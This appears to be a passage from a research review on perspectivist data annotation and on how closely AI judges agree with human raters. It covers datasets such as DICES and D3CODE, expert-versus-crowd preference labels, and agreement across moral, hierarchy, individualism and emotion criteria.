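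Davani and colleagues trained a model to predict each rater's label separately. It processed the text in shared layers, then passed the result to a small output layer for each rater. They tested it on 27,665 social media posts that 18 people had labelled for hate speech, with about three labels per post. The majority of its predicted labels matched the real majority slightly better than the predictions of a model trained on majority labels did (F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms, was 59.5 compared with 57.3). When the task was to label emotions, it did better on only two of six. But the spread of its predictions tracked human disagreement better than standard measures of a model's confidence, both for hate speech and for nearly all the emotions. Such a judge is useful even if it predicts the majority no better, because it can predict when people will disagree.

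Since then, according to Xu and Jurgens, researchers have moved from predicting the consensus to predicting individuals, then groups, and most recently the whole distribution of labels. Everyday practice has changed less. Kapania, Posada and colleagues (2026) reviewed research from seven conferences between 2020 and 2025, and argue that researchers who rely on the idea of "ground truth" still treat disagreement as technical noise.

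### How perspectivist annotation works

Perspectivism is the view that raters' differing labels should be kept and modelled. *The Impact of Annotator Personas on LLM Behavior Across the Perspectivism Spectrum* (Sarumi, Welch and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two versions. In weak perspectivism, researchers collect many labels per item but eventually merge them into one. In strong perspectivism, they keep all the labels from training through to evaluation.

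A perspectivist project usually gives raters short instructions and asks for their own view. It stores every label with an identifier for the rater, rather than only the winning label. Many projects still don't do this. When the independent researcher Anik Jha looked for datasets in which two kinds of rater had judged the same chatbot answers, two of the four candidates were unusable. In one, no two people had rated the same item, and the other included only combined scores.

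The project also records details about the raters, such as their age, country or moral values. Xu and Jurgens warn that this raises privacy concerns and risks treating a group as if all its members thought alike. Some questions aren't safe to ask everywhere, and a category that matters in one country, such as caste, may mean little in another.

Researchers can use those records to model individual raters or groups. A separate output layer for each rater works when each person has labelled many items. When thousands of people have labelled a few items each, representing each rater as a point in a shared space works better, because the model can learn from similar raters. Xu and Jurgens find that the most successful methods let raters differ but still use information from other raters to model each one.

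Finally, researchers compare a system's output with the distribution of labels. Plank calls this soft evaluation, in contrast to hard evaluation against a single label. Plank noted in 2022 that most papers proposing new methods for learning from disagreement still used hard evaluation.

All this requires many raters, and a language model may not be able to stand in for them. Sarumi and colleagues gave Llama 2 13B, a 2023 model, descriptions of different people and had it label two datasets as each person. On tweets about Brexit, agreement among the six human raters had an alpha of 0.35, while agreement among the simulated raters ranged from 0.55 to 0.81, depending on the settings. On abusive messages to chatbots, alpha was 0.65 for the humans and 0.60 to 0.93 for the simulated raters. Despite their different descriptions, the simulated raters mostly gave the same opinions. Newer models may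 do better, but a researcher would need human ratings to find out.

### Ten raters and one piece of advice

The chatbot in the earlier example advises an employee to correct a manager during a meeting. This time, ten people say whether the advice is appropriate, six from country A, where power distance is low, and four from country B, where it is high. These numbers are also invented.

| Raters | "Appropriate" | "Inappropriate" | Majority label | Soft label (share saying "appropriate") |
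|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 5 | 1 | Appropriate | 0.83 |
| Country B | 1 | 3 | Inappropriate | 0.25 |
| All ten | 6 | 4 | Appropriate | 0.60 |

The majority vote records only that the advice is appropriate. The soft label also records that four in ten people object. Only the group labels show that most of the objections come from one country. They also show that each country has a dissenter, so "people in B find this inappropriate" would be too simple.

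Now suppose that three judges each estimate the probability that a person will call the advice appropriate. A common way to score such an estimate is cross-entropy. If *p* is the share of people who said "appropriate" and *q* is the judge's estimate, it is:

$$H = -\,p\ln q-(1-p)\ln(1-q)$$

Lower is better, and the best possible estimate is *q* = *p*.

| Judge's estimate | Matches the overall majority? | Score against all ten | Score against A | Score against B |
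|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | Yes | 1.23 | **0.54** | 2.26 |
| 0.60 | Yes | **0.67** | 0.58 | 0.81 |
| 0.30 | No | 0.87 | 1.06 | **0.57** |

The first judge fits A best, the second fits the mixed pool best, and the third fits B best. Scored against the majority label, the first two are equally good and the third is wrong. But the third predicts the ten people's labels better than the first, because cross-entropy heavily penalises the first judge's near-certainty.

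Like an agreement rate, the soft label depends on who is recruited. It would be 0.54 if each country had equal weight. It is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.31 to 0.83 for all ten raters and 0.05 to 0.70 for the four from B. Aroyo and Welty found that the distribution of labels in their medical task became stable only with 15 or more raters per sentence. To estimate a separate distribution for each group, we need roughly that many raters in every group.

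### DICES: 350 conversations, 123 raters

In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) collected enough ratings to study disagreement about safety. The raters judged conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. For one part of the dataset, 173 people in the United States and India each rated some of 990 conversations, and each conversation received 60 to 70 ratings.

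The other part, DICES-350, has the cleaner design because all 123 raters, who lived in the United States, rated all 350 conversations. The researchers recruited them to balance age, gender and ethnicity, then removed 19 for poor work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. For each conversation, raters answered 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation, politics and policy violations, and a "yes" to any of them counted as an overall rating of "unsafe". Of the 36,400 overall ratings that remained, about 60% were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure".

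In-house safety experts labelled the same conversations and disagreed with the crowd's majority label on 34% of them. The experts said "unsafe" and the crowd said "safe" on 30% of the conversations, while the reverse happened on 4%. A judge that copied the experts perfectly would agree with the crowd majority only 66% of the time. Part of the gap may come from the majority rule, because a conversation that 45% of people find unsafe can still count as safe. The experts also write the guidelines for safety raters, so they may have been applying a stricter policy, while the crowd gave personal opinions.

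In DICES, which ethnic group agreed most depended on the measure. Latine raters had the highest chance-corrected agreement with one another, while white raters were the most likely to choose the same answer. These groups had 13 to 25 members each. DICES did not measure raters' moral values, so it can't show whether values explain the differences.

### D3CODE: 21 countries and six moral values

In *D3CODE*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) did measure values. They recruited 4,309 people from 21 countries in eight regions to rate how offensive 4,554 English social media comments were. Each person rated 40 comments on a five-point scale, and each comment received ratings from at least three people per region. Half of the comments were likely to divide people, and another 40% mentioned groups defined by gender, sexual orientation or religion.

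The raters also completed a questionnaire on six moral values: care, equality, proportionality (rewarding people according to merit), authority, loyalty and purity. The researchers used the answers to group raters with similar values into six clusters. They then compared how much the members of each cluster, and of each region, agreed with one another and with outsiders.

Chance-corrected agreement was very low everywhere, from 0.09 to 0.14 within regions and from 0.07 to 0.18 within moral clusters. In sub-Saharan Africa, people agreed with each other 1.36 times as much as with outsiders, while in the Chinese-influenced region of East and South-East Asia the ratio was 1.00. For the moral clusters, it ranged from 0.75 to 1.46. The people in the lowest-ratio cluster endorsed the moral statements least and agreed with outsiders more than with each other, so sharing a low score on a questionnaire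 evidently doesn't give people a shared standard. The choice of divisive comments pushed all these figures down.

The same team analysed the ratings by moral value in *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2023). On a scale from 0 to 4, average offensiveness ranged from 0.80 in Oceania and the Chinese-influenced region to 1.19 in the Arab countries. Care and purity were the only moral values that significantly explained part of the differences between regions. People who scored one point above their country's average for care, on a scale from 1 to 5, rated comments 0.14 points more offensive. For purity, the increase was 0.05 points.

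The researchers conclude that individuals' values matter more than their country's average. The estimate for a country's average level of care was larger than the estimate for an individual's own level, at 0.27 points, but not statistically significant. With only 21 countries, the study could easily have missed a real effect.

Authority, the value closest to hierarchy, did not significantly explain the regional differences. It could still matter a great deal for advice about managers or parents, because such advice is very different from a rude comment in an online argument.

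### When experts and crowds pick different winners

The choice of raters changes the labels even within one language and one task. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) measured the size of this effect, mainly in MultiPref, a set of 10,461 comparisons between answers from six language models. Two crowdworkers and two screened experts had judged each pair.

Each group had two raters, so it had a majority only when both agreed. The two experts disagreed on 50.1% of the comparisons, so Jha focused on the 2,885 comparisons in which both groups were unanimous. The groups gave different labels in 23.6% of these, counting a tie as a label, and named opposite winners in 9.2%. In the MT-Bench data, the benchmark's authors and recruited experts named opposite winners in 8.5% of 246 comparisons.

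Jha calls 9.2% a floor because unanimous comparisons are probably easier. Across all 10,461 comparisons, the share with opposite winners ranged from 2.5% to 29.8%, depending on the rule for split votes. The 2.5% comes from treating every split as a tie, which divides the same 265 or so reversals by a much larger total.

The study can't show how much of the 9.2% comes from expertise. Two pairs of crowdworkers would sometimes name opposite winners too, but each comparison had only two people from each group, so there is no way to measure how often.

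Despite the reversals, both groups of raters ranked each dataset's six models in the same order, because reversals in a model's favour largely cancelled those against it. Win rates still changed slightly. In MultiPref, switching from experts to the crowd moved a model's win rate by between −2.1 and +2.8 percentage points, enough to give one close pair of models a 38% chance of swapping places, although they did not.

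Jha then estimated the chance that at least one model would change rank if more models were spread over the same range of win rates.

| Models on the leaderboard | Gap between neighbours | Chance that the ranking changes |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4.0 points | 0.28 |
| 10 | 2.2 points | 0.86 |
| 20 | 1.1 points | 0.9997 |

When Jha resampled the real comparisons, the ranking of six models changed 28% of the time, which supports the first row. The other rows assume that the shifts follow a bell curve and are independent across models, and six models are too few to test these assumptions properly. A change in the ranking may be as small as two adjacent models swapping places.

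Jha next had three open-weight models judge 2,500 of the comparisons, showing each pair of answers in both orders. The table gives the models' agreement with each group, counting only comparisons where the model gave the same verdict in both orders. The last column instead uses the method Jha had chosen in advance, which combined the two verdicts and kept all the comparisons.

| Judge | Agrees with experts | Agrees with crowd | Crowd's lead | Crowd's lead, planned method |
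|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 46.9% | 53.8% | 6.9 points | 2.6 points |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 42.7% | 47.9% | 5.2 points | 4.3 points |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 43.2% | 46.9% | 3.7 points | 2.2 points |

All three judges agreed more with the crowd by both methods, but with the planned method the confidence intervals for two of them reached zero. Jha still counts these two as passing, partly because of a second measure. Jha also reports that an earlier run of the second judge, on half as many comparisons, found no significant difference.

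The cause is unknown. Jha first suggested that noise in the labels was hiding part of the judges' agreement. If so, steadier judges should have favoured the crowd more, but in the table's third column they favour it less, so Jha withdrew the explanation. That may have been premature, because three judges would fall into this order by chance one time in six, and the order disappears under the planned method. Another possible cause is that developers train models mainly on crowdworkers' preferences, but Jha had no information about these models' training data.

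Details of the set-up mattered more than the choice of raters. The judges reversed their verdict on 24% to 45% of comparisons when the two answers swapped places. When one judge was asked to reply with just a label instead of a small structured record, it agreed with its own earlier verdicts only 47% of the time. The results show that "agrees with humans 54% of the time" is incomplete unless we know which humans, though Jha doesn't claim that the findings apply to judges in general.

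### Objections to perspectivism

Some disagreement is error. Raters get tired, misread instructions or click through to get paid. Xu and Jurgens cite a study of four tasks in which people answered the same item inconsistently about 25% of the time. At that rate, two people with identical views would agree only about 75% of the time, so a perspectivist who treats every difference as a viewpoint will preserve a lot of noise.

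Researchers have ways to separate real disagreement from noise. One is to ask the same people twice. If they agree with each other much less than they agree with their own earlier answers, that suggests real differences of view. The D3CODE team included five harmless comments and dropped any rater who called one offensive. Aroyo and Welty flagged raters who consistently disagreed with both the crowd and every other individual, since more than one person usually holds a real minority view. This protects minorities only if the pool includes several of their members. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that even in DICES, with over a hundred ratings per conversation, they could not fully separate sincere beliefs from noise.

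A second objection is that demographic groups predict individual labels poorly. Assuming that a person thinks like the average member of their group is the ecological fallacy. Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, tested this on 5,002 American raters of toxic comments. They took a model with an output layer for each rater and added layers for groups defined by gender, age, education or sexual orientation. The group layers did not significantly improve the model, and randomly assigned groups did just as well. In the D3CODE ratings, likewise, differences between individuals accounted for 39.5% of the variance, compared with 2.9% for countries and 0.7% for regions.

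Zhang and Çöltekin (2026) reached a different result in *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations*, using partly the same data. Their model used each rater's combination of attributes, including political ideology, instead of one attribute at a time. It scored an F1 of 0.73 for hate speech and 0.65 for toxic comments, compared with 0.61 and 0.54 for a model that had a separate output layer for each rater. They argue that the earlier design failed because about 20 labels per person are too few to train a separate layer.

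But they split their data by text, not by rater, so nearly all the raters in the hate speech test had also appeared in the training data. Seven attributes together can come close to identifying one person, so the model may have partly learned individual raters' habits. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) supports this suspicion. Language models trained on five datasets, covering topics such as politeness and offensiveness, did not predict new raters' answers any better when given the raters' demographic attributes.

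A judge shouldn't guess a user's values from their age or nationality. Group labels are still useful for checking whether a judge suits a population. Individual differences largely average out over hundreds of raters, but a difference between countries does not, even if it explains little of the variance. If a company validates a judge only in country A, the judge's errors in country B will tend to go in the same direction.

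A judge may also have good reason not to follow a group's view, even when that view has been measured accurately. A majority might find any mention of gay people offensive, and a judge that learned this standard would help to silence gay people. Davani and colleagues, who built D3CODE, accept that defining harm by a culture's values can conflict with fairness to marginalised people within that culture. They don't treat any culture's labels as more correct than another's, and they warn against using their results to set moderation policy.

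Perspectivist data can't settle whom a judge should agree with. Xu and Jurgens observe that most work on fairness in the field reports differences between groups without saying what outcome would be fair. Majority voting has the same problem and makes it worse, because it automatically follows the majority and deletes the evidence that anyone objected. With separate labels, a developer can at least see when the people mentioned in a comment rate it differently from everyone else, then decide whose view should count or apply a rule about rights that no vote can override.

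The most practical objection is that a system must eventually either show a response or withhold it. Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran reply that we can keep the separate labels until the last step and then combine them with a rule that suits the use. Suppose we judge that offending one reader is three times as bad as needlessly withholding the response from another. If a share *p* of readers would take offence, withholding is better when 3*p* is greater than 1 − *p*, or when *p* is above 25%. In the ten-rater example, 40% object, so the system would withhold advice that the majority approved. It could also send such divided cases to a person.

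A company that thinks the two errors are equally bad would set the threshold at 50% and show the advice. Both companies can use the same ten ratings, but if the dataset had kept only the majority label, the first company would have to hire the raters again.

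## Does agreement change from one value domain to another?

Agreement between AI judges and people varies with what they assess, sometimes by a lot within a single study. But no published study appears to compare hierarchy, individualism and emotion with the same judge, the same raters and enough items, so it is still unknown whether judges do worse on hierarchy than on the other two.

Some recent studies on related topics don't fill this gap. The individualism study has no human raters, the study of emotion norms has no AI judges, and the study of deference is about how chatbots treat their users, not how people should treat their bosses.

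### Care, loyalty and authority

Psychologists call the six moral values in the D3CODE questionnaire moral foundations. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026), a study of moral reasoning across languages, comes closest to the comparison we want because it reports a separate kappa for each foundation. It compares two people's scores on a set of items with the median score from language models.

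| Foundation | Kappa with the two people's average | With person A | With person B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Equality | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Authority | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| Purity | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| Loyalty | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| Proportionality | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The models agreed with people better about care than about authority, whichever human reference we use. The rest of the order is much less certain because the researchers deliberately chose difficult items as a worst case, and only two people rated them. The two people also gave exactly the same score to between 75% and 95% of the items on each foundation, so the low kappas may partly reflect rare scores. The zeros could mean that one side gave every item the same score.

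*Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) compares models' ratings of the severity of moral violations with average human ratings from 2015. The models ranked the violations roughly as people did. But they rated violations of care, fairness and liberty more severely than people did, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity (another name for purity) less severely. The gap was largest for loyalty.

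A study of one domain can easily miss a shift like this, because the shift may not change any rankings within that domain. It matters when a judge compares responses from different domains. Suppose people rate betraying a team and being cruel to a stranger as equally serious, with a 3 for each. A judge that scores loyalty violations half a point lower than people do, and care violations half a point higher, will give them 2.5 and 3.5 and so rank cruelty as worse.

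Authority isn't always the harder domain. Howard, Su and Fraser (2026), in *Cross-Cultural Value Attribution in Large Vision-Language Models*, had three models classify 239 World Values Survey questions by the moral foundation they measure, and kept the 88 on which at least two models agreed. They used these questions to score countries on each foundation, and compared the scores for 15 countries with those from a questionnaire designed to measure moral foundations. The rank correlations were at least 0.84 for authority, loyalty and sanctity, but weak or negative for the other foundations, which the researchers therefore dropped.

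This doesn't prove that models understand authority better than care. An earlier study that Howard and colleagues cite found that populations differ most on authority, loyalty and purity, and less on care, equality and proportionality. When countries barely differ on a value, even well-chosen questions can produce a weak correlation.

The best models can closely match people's overall moral verdicts. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 agreed with the human majority on 88% to 89% of labels, while the human raters agreed with one another on 88%. The comparison slightly favours the models, because they only had to match the majority. Agreement varied by domain, and several models exceeded 90% on commonsense morality.

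However, the models and the people often gave different moral reasons for their verdicts. This matters because a judge that applies a different standard from people can agree with them on one set of cases and disagree on another.

### Hierarchy and authority

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) reports some of the largest differences between criteria. The study collected 2,500 replies from 25 models to 20 everyday prompts. Three judges, built on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each rated all the replies on five traits, except those from its own developer's models. A pool of 151 people from English-speaking countries rated 300 of the replies on the same traits, and at least two people usually rated each reply.

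The correlation between the judges' and the people's ratings of those 300 replies ranged from 0.14 for deference to 0.60 for guardedness (caution and a tendency to refuse ambiguous requests). The table gives intraclass correlations for all five traits. The figures for people show the reliability of their average rating, while those in the last column show the reliability of a single judge.

| Trait of the reply | Judges with people | People with one another | Judges with one another |
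|---|---|---|---|
| Guardedness (cautious, refuses) | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.82 |
| Verbosity (adds disclaimers and offers) | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.61 |
| Responsiveness (adapts and engages) | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.49 |
| Boldness (original, opinionated) | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.43 |
| Deference (stays in scope, withholds judgment) | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.31 |

People disagreed so much about deference (their ratings had a reliability of 0.20) that even a perfect judge could reach a correlation of only about 0.45, compared with 0.66 for guardedness. The judges achieved about 31% of the possible correlation for deference and 91% for guardedness, so disagreement among people explains only part of the gap between the two. Responsiveness supports this, because people agreed even less about it than about deference, yet the judges matched their average rating much better.

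The gap between 0.14 for deference and 0.60 for guardedness is too large to be due to chance in a sample of 300 replies. But both figures may be somewhat high, because Contreras chose the replies to cover the full range of the judges' scores. Averaging each model's replies raised the correlations to 0.38 and 0.78. A judge can therefore be fairly good at ranking models by their caution while misjudging many individual replies.

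In this study, deference is a trait of the model's reply, not a social norm. A deferential reply stays within the request, treats the user's instructions as fixed and withholds the model's own judgment. Suppose an employee asks how to correct a manager in a meeting. A reply that only explains how to do it is deferential. A reply that suggests waiting until afterwards, out of respect for the manager, would score lower on deference because it questions the request, even though it shows more respect for workplace hierarchy.

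So the correlation of 0.14 shows that judges can do badly on a trait that depends on unstated conversational norms, but it isn't evidence that they misunderstand hierarchy. Contreras suggests that the judges may apply different norms for what counts as deferential.

### Individualism and collectivism

The best-known kind of evidence on individualism comes from auditing the advice models give. In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash ten personal dilemmas, such as whether to accept an arranged marriage or challenge a manager. The prompts came from imagined users in ten countries. Two judges, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3, scored all 840 replies from 1 to 5 for individualism, autonomy, deference to authority and family orientation.

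The two judges' individualism scores correlated at 0.575. Jeripity Venkata treats this as evidence that the scores are valid, but did not check them against human ratings and acknowledges that both judges may share the individualist leaning that the audit was meant to measure.

Two automated measures can agree with each other without either agreeing with people. Contreras also asked the 25 models to describe their own behaviour. On responsiveness, these descriptions correlated at 0.53 with the judges' ratings but only 0.18 with people's. The difference was barely significant (p = 0.04) and wouldn't survive a correction for testing five traits, so this evidence is tentative.

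On the other three scales (autonomy, authority and family), Llama's scores stayed close to the neutral 3, with standard deviations below 0.4. DeepSeek's scores varied more on authority and family, with standard deviations of 1.19 and 0.88. Jeripity Venkata used only DeepSeek's scores for these three scales, so the audit's findings about authority come from one unvalidated judge.

Llama's narrow range may come from the rubric. The prompt requires four scores but defines the scale only once, with 1 as strongly collectivist, 3 as balanced and 5 as strongly individualist. A 5 for authority could therefore mean a lot of deference or very little. A score of 3 is a reasonable response to an unclear instruction, so the result doesn't show that authority is harder to judge than individualism.

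The audit compares the judges' scores with national averages from the World Values Survey, whose respondents answered general questions and never saw the advice. From this comparison, it concludes that the advice was on average 0.76 points too individualist.

The two scales also don't appear to match. According to the paper, 1 and 5 stand for the lowest and highest possible answers to a survey question. Yet it lists China's average on the authority question as exactly 1.00 and Mexico's as exactly 5.00. That would mean every respondent in China gave one extreme answer and every respondent in Mexico gave the other. More likely, the rescaling set the lowest-scoring country to 1 and the highest to 5. If so, a point on the survey scale isn't equivalent to a point on the judges' scale, and the gap of 0.76 has no clear meaning.

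We have no reliable figure for agreement between AI judges and humans on individualism. LLM-GLOBE had human scores to compare with its jury's on two forms of collectivism, but for only about eight test answers each.

### Emotional expression

*Expressing Social Emotions* (Bhattacharyya, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) compared models with people on emotions that connect people, such as friendliness and guilt, and emotions that assert the self, such as pride and anger. The human data came from an earlier study of 598 European Americans and Latin Americans, who rated how strongly they would express each emotion in four everyday situations on a scale from 1 to 6. Latin Americans said they would express the emotions that connect people more strongly than those that assert the self, and European Americans said the reverse.

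The researchers had six models answer the same questions as if they were members of each group, with 190 answers per question. All six reproduced the Latin American pattern but reversed the European American one. The models' answers were also far more uniform than people's, and raising the sampling temperature, which makes outputs more random, did little to change this. For the Latin American roles, asking in English instead of Spanish brought most models closer to the human results.

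This study tests how well a model imitates a group, not how well it judges. A model that imitates a group poorly might still recognise what its members find appropriate, just as someone who can't imitate an accent may recognise it. The participants also said how they would express an emotion, not how they would rate someone else for expressing it.

The study suggests the hypothesis that a judge with these models' picture of European Americans may underrate advice that encourages them to show pride or anger. To test this, researchers would have to collect ratings of such advice from both groups. They should also use newer judges, since the six models included GPT-4o mini and Mistral 7B.

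In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), three experts and three models rated conversations for empathy using several frameworks. The table shows the results for two criteria from one framework. "Examples" means the prompt included sample ratings, and "reasoning" means the model reasoned step by step.

| | Empathy: examples | Empathy: reasoning | Relevance: examples | Relevance: reasoning |
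|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with experts | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o with experts | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with experts | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Experts with one another (median) | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

With the right prompt, Gemini agreed with the experts about empathy as well as the experts agreed with one another, but the other two judges did not. Which criterion is harder also depends on the judge, since Claude did better on relevance and GPT-4o with reasoning did better on empathy. No general claim about how well AI judges rate empathy would therefore be true of all three models.

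A high human ceiling doesn't guarantee a good judge either, as Omar and colleagues found with ratings of loneliness.

None of these tests covers norms of emotional expression, such as whether an employee should cry in front of colleagues. Judging empathy means rating how well a reply responds to someone's feelings, and judging loneliness means recognising a feeling that a text describes. A judge could do both accurately and still apply one culture's standard for when people should show their feelings.

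### Naming a value and assessing how someone expresses it

An AI judge may recognise which value a response expresses but misjudge whether it does so convincingly. *Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?* (Tan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured these two abilities separately in Singapore. Models answered survey questions in the role of, for example, a Chinese Buddhist, and a judge built on Mistral Small 3.1 compared each answer with one from GPT-4.1. Three people who were Singaporean or had lived in Singapore for at least five years judged 100 of the same comparisons.

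| Criterion | Judge with people (weighted kappa) | People with one another |
|---|---|---|
| Value: does the answer fit the group's most common survey response? | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Persona: are the tone and reasoning authentic? | 0.32 | 0.39 |
| Overall winner | 0.57 | 0.55 |

The judge did about half as well on persona as on value, but people also agreed with each other much less about persona. Relative to the human ceiling, the judge reached about 82% on persona and slightly more than 100% on value. So most of the drop reflects how hard persona is for everyone to judge, and with only 100 comparisons, the rest could be chance.

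The value criterion also tests reading comprehension more than knowledge of Singaporean values, because the judge and the raters were given the correct survey response and only had to decide which answer fitted it better. The results aren't broken down by topic, although the survey shows that Singapore's subgroups differ much more on religion than on social trust.

In *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?*, Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026) tested only whether models could recognize values. They gave models 1,000 short Russian texts, 100 for each of Schwartz's ten basic values, and asked which value each text expressed. The 20 models that produced usable results chose the reference value for 68% of the texts on average. The best, Gemma-4-26B, did so for 86%.

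The results varied widely by value. The models identified 82% of texts about benevolence (concern for people close to us), 61% of those about tradition, and 48% of those about universalism (concern for all people and nature). They mislabelled 30% of the universalism texts as benevolence but made the opposite error only 3% of the time. An audit using these labels would count some appeals to equal rights as concern for friends and family.

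The frequency of such errors varied by model. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B mislabeled 80% of the universalism texts as benevolence, while Gemma-4-26B made most of the common errors fairly rarely.

These percentages measure agreement with labels that two other models chose. The researchers kept only texts on which those two models agreed, which probably made the task easier. Two people then labeled each text. Both chose the reference label for 611 texts, and on these the 20 models averaged 71%. The two people agreed with each other on 62% of all the texts (kappa 0.58). Comparing the models with people isn't quite fair to the models, because the people had definitions and examples of the ten values and the models saw only the values' names.

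In the earlier selection stage, agreement between the two models varied widely even among values related to hierarchy. The second model agreed with 58% of the first model's labels for power, 55% for tradition and 27% for conformity. For self-direction, the value closest to individualism, it agreed with 20%. These figures measure agreement between models, not with people, but they suggest that a single figure for "hierarchy" could hide large differences.

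Howard and colleagues had GPT-5.4 assign short descriptions of values to moral foundations and compared its labels for 50 of them with labels from the paper's three authors. Kappa ranged from 0.42 to 0.63 between the model and the authors, and from 0.40 to 0.52 among the authors. The model agreed with the authors about as much as they agreed with each other, but three colleagues who designed a study together are not a broad pool of raters.

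People agree less when there are more raters and the texts are more ordinary. In *Whose Values?* (2025), 1,079 people made 32,370 judgments about which Schwartz values appeared in 5,211 social media posts. Agreement was low both among people and between people and models. Each person labelled about 30 posts, so the study shows much better than the others how differently people read the same text.

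A model can still predict the average human label well. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) tested a model on 4,503 posts that each had at least four human labels. Its typical error against the average label was 1.45 points, compared with 1.74 for an individual person. The measure squares each error before averaging, so it penalises large errors heavily. A model can therefore do well on it by avoiding extreme scores, even if it is poor at telling which posts express a value most strongly. The result also doesn't show that the model can predict how any one reader would label a post.

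### Evidence that judges do well on every criterion

*CURE* (Vo and Koyejo, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against a large difference between criteria. In the study, ten models explained what was appropriate in a range of cultural situations. A judge built on GPT-5 scored the explanations on four qualities, and three trained people scored 400 of them with the same rubrics.

The four qualities were coverage (whether the explanation includes the whole norm), specificity (whether it gives the norm of the particular subgroup), connotation (whether it interprets a cultural symbol correctly) and coherence (whether it connects the person, the situation and the norm). The judge's correlation with people was between 0.72 and 0.81 on all four. People's agreement with one another (Krippendorff's alpha) was between 0.65 and 0.79. The judge's kappa with people on whether the model had reached the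 right verdict was 0.79, close to the 0.82 among people.

These are good results, and the differences between the qualities are small. With 100 explanations per quality, correlations of 0.72 and 0.81 aren't significantly different. The researchers also found that the judge had confused length with coherence. They partly corrected this by adjusting for length, which raised the correlation for coherence from 0.75 to 0.81. If they developed and tested the adjustment on the same explanations, 0.81 is probably a little too high.

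But CURE's four qualities aren't value domains. The judge and the raters mostly compared an explanation with a written norm or a description of a symbol. In the manager example, they would check whether a reply mentions that junior staff should raise errors privately, without having to decide for themselves whether the reply is respectful. Three raters also can't belong to all the cultures in a dataset that covers up to 145 countries, so their agreement with the judge doesn't show that members of those cultures would agree with it.

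The judge and people disagreed mainly on the less clear-cut cases. Of the 78 explanations on which they differed most, 38% involved fine distinctions between subgroups and 32% involved conflicting norms.

*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) kept the items, judges and raters the same and changed only the rubric. Five AI judges and three people rated answers to questions about culture. On task quality, the average correlation between a judge and a person was 0.42, or 88% of the correlation between two people. On two more subjective rubrics it was 0.21 and 0.24, or 58% and 66% of the human level. Human agreement was lower on the subjective rubrics, but the judges' agreement with people fell further.

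An AI judge can agree closely with a human rater on one criterion and only slightly on another, even when both score the same responses. In *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026), one person and a judge built on Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 1,238 responses on four criteria. Weighted kappa was 0.83 on one criterion, 0.26 on another and about 0.1 on the other two.

The low figures have different causes. Where kappa was 0.26, the judge ranked the responses almost as the person did, with a rank correlation of 0.88, but scored them 0.8 points higher on average. Rescaling could largely fix this calibration error. On the two worst criteria, the rank correlations were only 0.28 and 0.24, and the person gave almost every response a zero while the judge's averages were above 0.5. Because there was only one rater, we can't tell whether other Igbo speakers would have been as strict.

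These studies suggest that agreement may depend more on the type of rubric than on the value domain. Judges tend to do well when they can compare a response with a written norm or look for something visible, such as a refusal. They do worse when the rubric depends on an unstated standard, such as what counts as an authentic tone. Vishnubhotla and colleagues also suggest that judges may be better at detecting clear, surface-level signals than at assessing anything nuanced or dependent on context. A rubric for hierarchy could be either type, depending on how the designer writes it.

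### Which results can be compared?

The table lists the main validations and includes the individualism audit to show what that audit lacks. Two figures separated by a semicolon are in the same order as the criteria in that row.

| Study | Domain or criterion | Judge | Raters and items | Judge with people | Human ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* | Care; authority | Median of language models | 2 people, difficult items | Kappa 0.41; 0.24 | 75–95% exact matches |
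| Contreras | Deference; guardedness of a reply | Panel of three models | 151 people, 300 replies | Correlation 0.14; 0.60 | Highest possible correlation 0.45; 0.66 |
| Jeripity Venkata | Individualism | Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3 | No people, 840 replies | None | None |
| *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* | Empathy | Three models | 3 experts, conversations | Reliability 0.29–0.55 | 0.53 |
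| Tan and colleagues | Fit with a survey answer; authentic persona | Mistral Small 3.1 | 3 people, 100 comparisons | Weighted kappa 0.63; 0.32 | 0.61; 0.39 |
| Chetvergov and colleagues | Schwartz value in a text | 20 models | 2 people per text, 611 texts where both chose the reference value | 71% | 62% on all 1,000 texts |
| Howard and colleagues | Moral foundation of a value | GPT-5.4 | 3 authors, 50 descriptions | Kappa 0.42–0.63 | 0.40–0.52 |
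| Vo and Koyejo | Four qualities of cultural explanations | GPT-5 | 3 trained people, 400 explanations | Correlation 0.72–0.81 | Alpha 0.65–0.79 |
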